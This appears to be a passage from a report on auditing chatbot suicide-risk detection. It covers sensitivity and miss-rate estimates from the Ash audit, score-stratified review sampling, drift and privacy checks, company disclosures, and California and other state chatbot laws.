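The audit so far could find only failures that the judge had detected. To check the judge, clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six true cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five other conversations, so its PPV was 6 out of 11, or 55%. Ash's replies included crisis resources in all six true cases.

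The judge caught all six true cases, a sensitivity of 100%, but a judge that caught only 54% of true cases would still catch six in a row about once in 40 tries. The 95% interval for sensitivity therefore runs from 54% to 100%. The interval for the PPV is also wide, about 23% to 83%.

The researchers used the "rule of three" to limit how common complete failures could be, meaning true cases where the user got no crisis resources at all. If a share p of all conversations are failures, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

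(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

With 600 conversations and no failures, the limit is 3 / 600, or 0.5%.

Even with an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate, the random sample alone can't rule out that half of the users at risk got no crisis resources. About 1% of the sampled conversations were true cases, so 20,000 conversations would contain roughly 200, and a 0.5% failure rate would mean 100 of those were missed. To show that no more than a tenth were missed, the limit would have to be 0.1%, which requires 3,000 random conversations without a single failure.

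The researchers also offer a much lower estimate. They reason that if the judge catches at least 54% of true cases, the three failures it helped find imply at most about 3 / 0.54 = 5.5 in all 20,000 conversations. This assumes that Ash's replies fail no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it flags, but both Ash and the judge could easily miss a user who hints at self-harm in unusual words. The estimate also treats the three failures as an exact count. Chance could produce only three even if the expected number were almost 9, which would raise the estimate to about 9 / 0.54 = 16. The true number is probably far below 100, because the judge would have to miss most of the failures for the total to be that high, but the study doesn't establish that it's as low as 5.5.

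### Finding enough true cases

In a general-purpose assistant, true cases are rarer. At a base rate of 0.15%, a provider that wants to find 100 true cases has to read about 67,000 randomly chosen conversations. At three minutes each, that's about 3,300 hours. If the trigger had caught all 100, its miss rate would be no more than about 3% by the rule of three.

The provider can read far fewer conversations if it samples high-scoring ones more heavily. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a month, with the same distribution of scores as in the earlier example at a 0.15% base rate. There are 1,500 true cases, and 930 of them reach the banner's threshold of 3, so the sensitivity is 62%. To estimate this figure, the provider reads one in ten of the flagged conversations and a smaller share at each lower score.

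| Score | Conversations | Share read | Number read | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 9,800 | 1 in 10 | 980 | 93 | 930 |
| 2 | 43,400 | 1 in 15 | 2,890 | 23 | 345 |
| 1 | 140,300 | 1 in 33 | 4,250 | 5 | 165 |
| 0 | 806,500 | 1 in 160 | 5,040 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 13,160 | 121 | 1,440 |

When cases are weighted as in the calibration example, each true case with a score of 2 represents 15. The estimated sensitivity is then 930 / 1,440, or 65%, which is close to the true value. Without weighting, the provider would report 93 / 121, or 77%. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 20 true cases, and the provider would need about 40,000 random conversations to estimate sensitivity as precisely.

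The audit is weakest in the bottom row, where the score is 0. That row contains 60 true cases, but a sample of 5,040 will miss all of them about 70% of the time. If reviewers find one, it counts as 160 cases in the estimate, and the estimated sensitivity drops to 58%. If they find none, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 480 cases, which would put the sensitivity at 48%.

To find users the score missed, the provider could have a language model give an overall verdict on every conversation that scored 0, then have reviewers read many of those it flags. If it flags 2%, the reviewers will be choosing from about 16,000 conversations instead of 806,500. They should also read some of the unflagged conversations, since the model could miss the same users as the score.

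### An audit procedure

A provider could run the following checks on Martin's checklist.

| When | Check | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | Log the marks, total, threshold, model version and intervention | Any gap in the log |
| Weekly | Count flags and marks for each item | A change larger than normal variation |
| Weekly | Score a fixed set of labelled conversations again | Any change in the marks |
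| Monthly | Have people read flagged and unflagged conversations, sampled by score | PPV or sensitivity below a limit set in advance |
| Quarterly | Combine the monthly samples by language, age group and product | A group with worse results, or too few cases to judge |
| Before a model update | Run the old and new versions on the same conversations | Serious cases that only the old version flags |

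**Records.** The provider needs to log unflagged conversations too, so that it can sample them and weight each case correctly. For most conversations, it can keep the marks and the total without the text. It should also record complaints and outside reports. Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns raised by users or third parties, and each such report may reveal a conversation that the automated system missed. The provider can't calculate a miss rate from these reports, since nobody notices most missed cases, but it can use them to decide where to look.

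Reviewers should get flagged and unflagged conversations mixed together, with the score and any banner removed. If they know that every conversation is a suspected miss, they may look for reasons to confirm or dismiss that suspicion. In the Ash audit, the psychologists agreed on 97% of the conversations they both read. That is about nine-tenths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and much better than the agreement among the psychiatrists, discussed in an earlier section, who rated chatbot replies.

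An audit may find too few cases in a smaller group to estimate the trigger's miss rate there precisely. For example, only 20 of the 100 true cases it finds may come from Spanish speakers. Even if the trigger caught all 20, the miss rate for that group could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The provider can sample Spanish conversations more heavily and reweight them, as it does for high scores.

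**Drift.** Suppose the checklist flags about 2,450 of 250,000 conversations in a normal week. If only chance were at work, the count would stay between roughly 2,300 and 2,600 nearly every week. The real range may be wider because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so the provider should check it against past weeks. If the count leaves the range, the users or the model may have changed. Running the model on the fixed set again helps to tell which. If it marks those conversations differently than before, the model has changed. Otherwise, the users probably have.

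**Privacy.** More than 12,000 of the conversations in the monthly sample belong to people the trigger never flagged. The provider should ask users in advance whether reviewers may read their chats for the audit, as Slingshot AI did. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the provider can compare the two groups' scores without reading any chats. If a much larger share of those who refuse score 3 or higher, the audit doesn't represent them well.

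Removing names can prevent reviewers from contacting a user who is in danger. The Ash researchers could not have contacted anyone, because they couldn't trace the conversations to users. A provider could sample recent conversations and have a separate team hold the key to users' identities, but it has to decide beforehand when that team may use the key, and tell users.

An auditor from outside the company should be able to draw the sample of conversations, since a company that chooses them itself can avoid the worst ones without meaning to. The auditor can work on the company's premises and take away only counts.

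The grounds for suspending a trigger should depend on what it does. Suppose a trigger sends messages to users' relatives, and the provider reviews 50 of them and finds that only 15 were justified. The 95% interval for the share justified is 18% to 45%, which is below the 50% threshold set earlier for such messages, so the provider should stop sending them. A single message that exposes someone to a violent relative could also be enough reason to stop until the provider knows how it happened.

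If a banner is faulty, the provider should replace it with a cruder one, such as one that appears after any mention of suicide, and accept the extra false alarms until it has fixed the fault. Switching the banner off would leave users like Ruth with even less help. The person who owns the trigger should be able to replace the banner or fix the fault without waiting for permission.

### What an additive score shows and hides

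Additive scores are easier to audit than overall verdicts because an auditor can see which item went wrong. Suppose a model normally marks a stated plan in 250 conversations a week, and an update cuts that to 170. Chance would rarely move this count by more than about 50, so the drop would be obvious. But the total number of weekly flags would fall by at most 80 from its usual 2,450, which is well within normal variation. A provider using overall verdicts would have only that total to watch, so it could fail to notice that the model was missing about a third of the stated plans it used to catch.

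Anyone can redo the addition and confirm that the provider used the approved threshold. After a complaint, the provider can show which sentence led to each mark.

There is no such sentence for an item that the model failed to mark. If the model doesn't understand the code of shapes and colours, the user's score is 0, the same as someone who asked for a soup recipe. The total is wrong even though the arithmetic is transparent. Two marking errors can also cancel out in the number of flags. If an update makes the model mark isolation too often and goodbyes too rarely, that number may stay the same while the banner goes to different people.

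The audit should therefore check the model's mark for each item as well as the final decision. For each item, reviewers can read some conversations where the model marked it present and some where it marked it absent, without seeing the marks. They should spend most of their effort on conversations where the model marked a stated plan absent, since missing a plan does the most harm.

### What companies publish

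In the documents compared here, Slingshot AI has published much more about misses than the larger companies have, but its figures still leave a wide range of possibilities. The last column shows what California will require companies to report from 2027.

| | Ash audit | Anthropic's protocol | OpenAI, October 2025 | California's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 1% of sampled conversations | Not given | 0.15% of weekly users | Not required |
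| Number of flags or referrals | Given for the sample | Not given | Not given | Required |
| PPV | 55%, for the judge | Not given | Not given | Not required |
| Missed cases | Three found, with an upper limit | Not given | Not given | Not required |

Anthropic writes that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems but doesn't give the results, and OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates. Either company could publish its detector's positive predictive value and miss rate, with uncertainty intervals, and the number of conversations people had read, without revealing items or thresholds that would help someone evade the trigger.

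### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. It is debatable whether a general-purpose assistant counts, but Anthropic's protocol follows the statute's wording closely enough to suggest that the company wrote it with this law in mind.

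Under SB 243, a company must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish its details, and refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The statute sets no minimum number of warning signs. Ruth wrote that she had a plan to end her life, so a provider whose only trigger was the unit-weighted checklist would apparently break the law by not showing her a referral. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Providers therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to have a separate rule for statements like Ruth's.

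From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data. That count is a poor measure of how well a trigger works. In the example with a million conversations, lowering the banner's threshold from 3 to 2 would raise the count from 9,800 to 53,200, but the number of true cases reached only from 930 to 1,275. A company with a high count might have a sensitive trigger, one that produces many false alarms, or more users in distress.

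SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. A company could cite SAD PERSONS, which researchers have studied for decades, even though much of that research shows that it predicts poorly. A better reading would require evidence that the method works on the company's own conversations.

California amended the law in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law keeps the crisis protocol, replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a longer set, and leaves the annual report unchanged. Most of the new rules apply from July 2027. If a company decides there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct route to a helpline. It shouldn't notify the parent if that could put the child in serious danger. After sending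 such a notice, or learning that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, the company must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

SB 1119 also requires independent child-safety audits. The first is due by January 2029, or before launch for a later product, and audits then repeat every two years. A company also needs an audit before releasing a major change that it has assessed as increasing the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor's report must describe the testing behind each safety measure, but the law sets no minimum sensitivity and doesn't require anyone to read unflagged conversations. The auditor gets access to "all documentation reasonably necessary", which may or may not include chats. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of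 AI auditors and bars them from auditing companies in which they have a financial interest.

The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state's attorney general can request the full report if there is cause, but must keep it confidential. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. Drafts of SB 1119 included an annual public report on the audits, according to CalMatters, and a process for qualified researchers, according to another California Legislature analysis. Legislators removed all of these provisions before the bills passed, although SB 1119 later brought back audits for products that children use.

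*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws in 15 states by late August, not counting SB 1119. In June, Eichen and Leong (2026, *Chatbot laws*) compared 12 states' laws and found that all of them address how a chatbot should handle expressions of self-harm. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover most conversational AI open to the public, so the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't easily avoid them by arguing that it isn't a companion.

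New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect in January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both laws require companies to publish their protocols and yearly referral counts (Oregon Legislature, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*; Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*).

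The states also differ in what a company has to detect. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders, while Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people. Each of these targets needs its own trigger and its own audit. If a provider only added them to Martin's checklist as two more items, someone who is starving herself but shows no other sign on the list would score a single point and never reach a threshold of 3.
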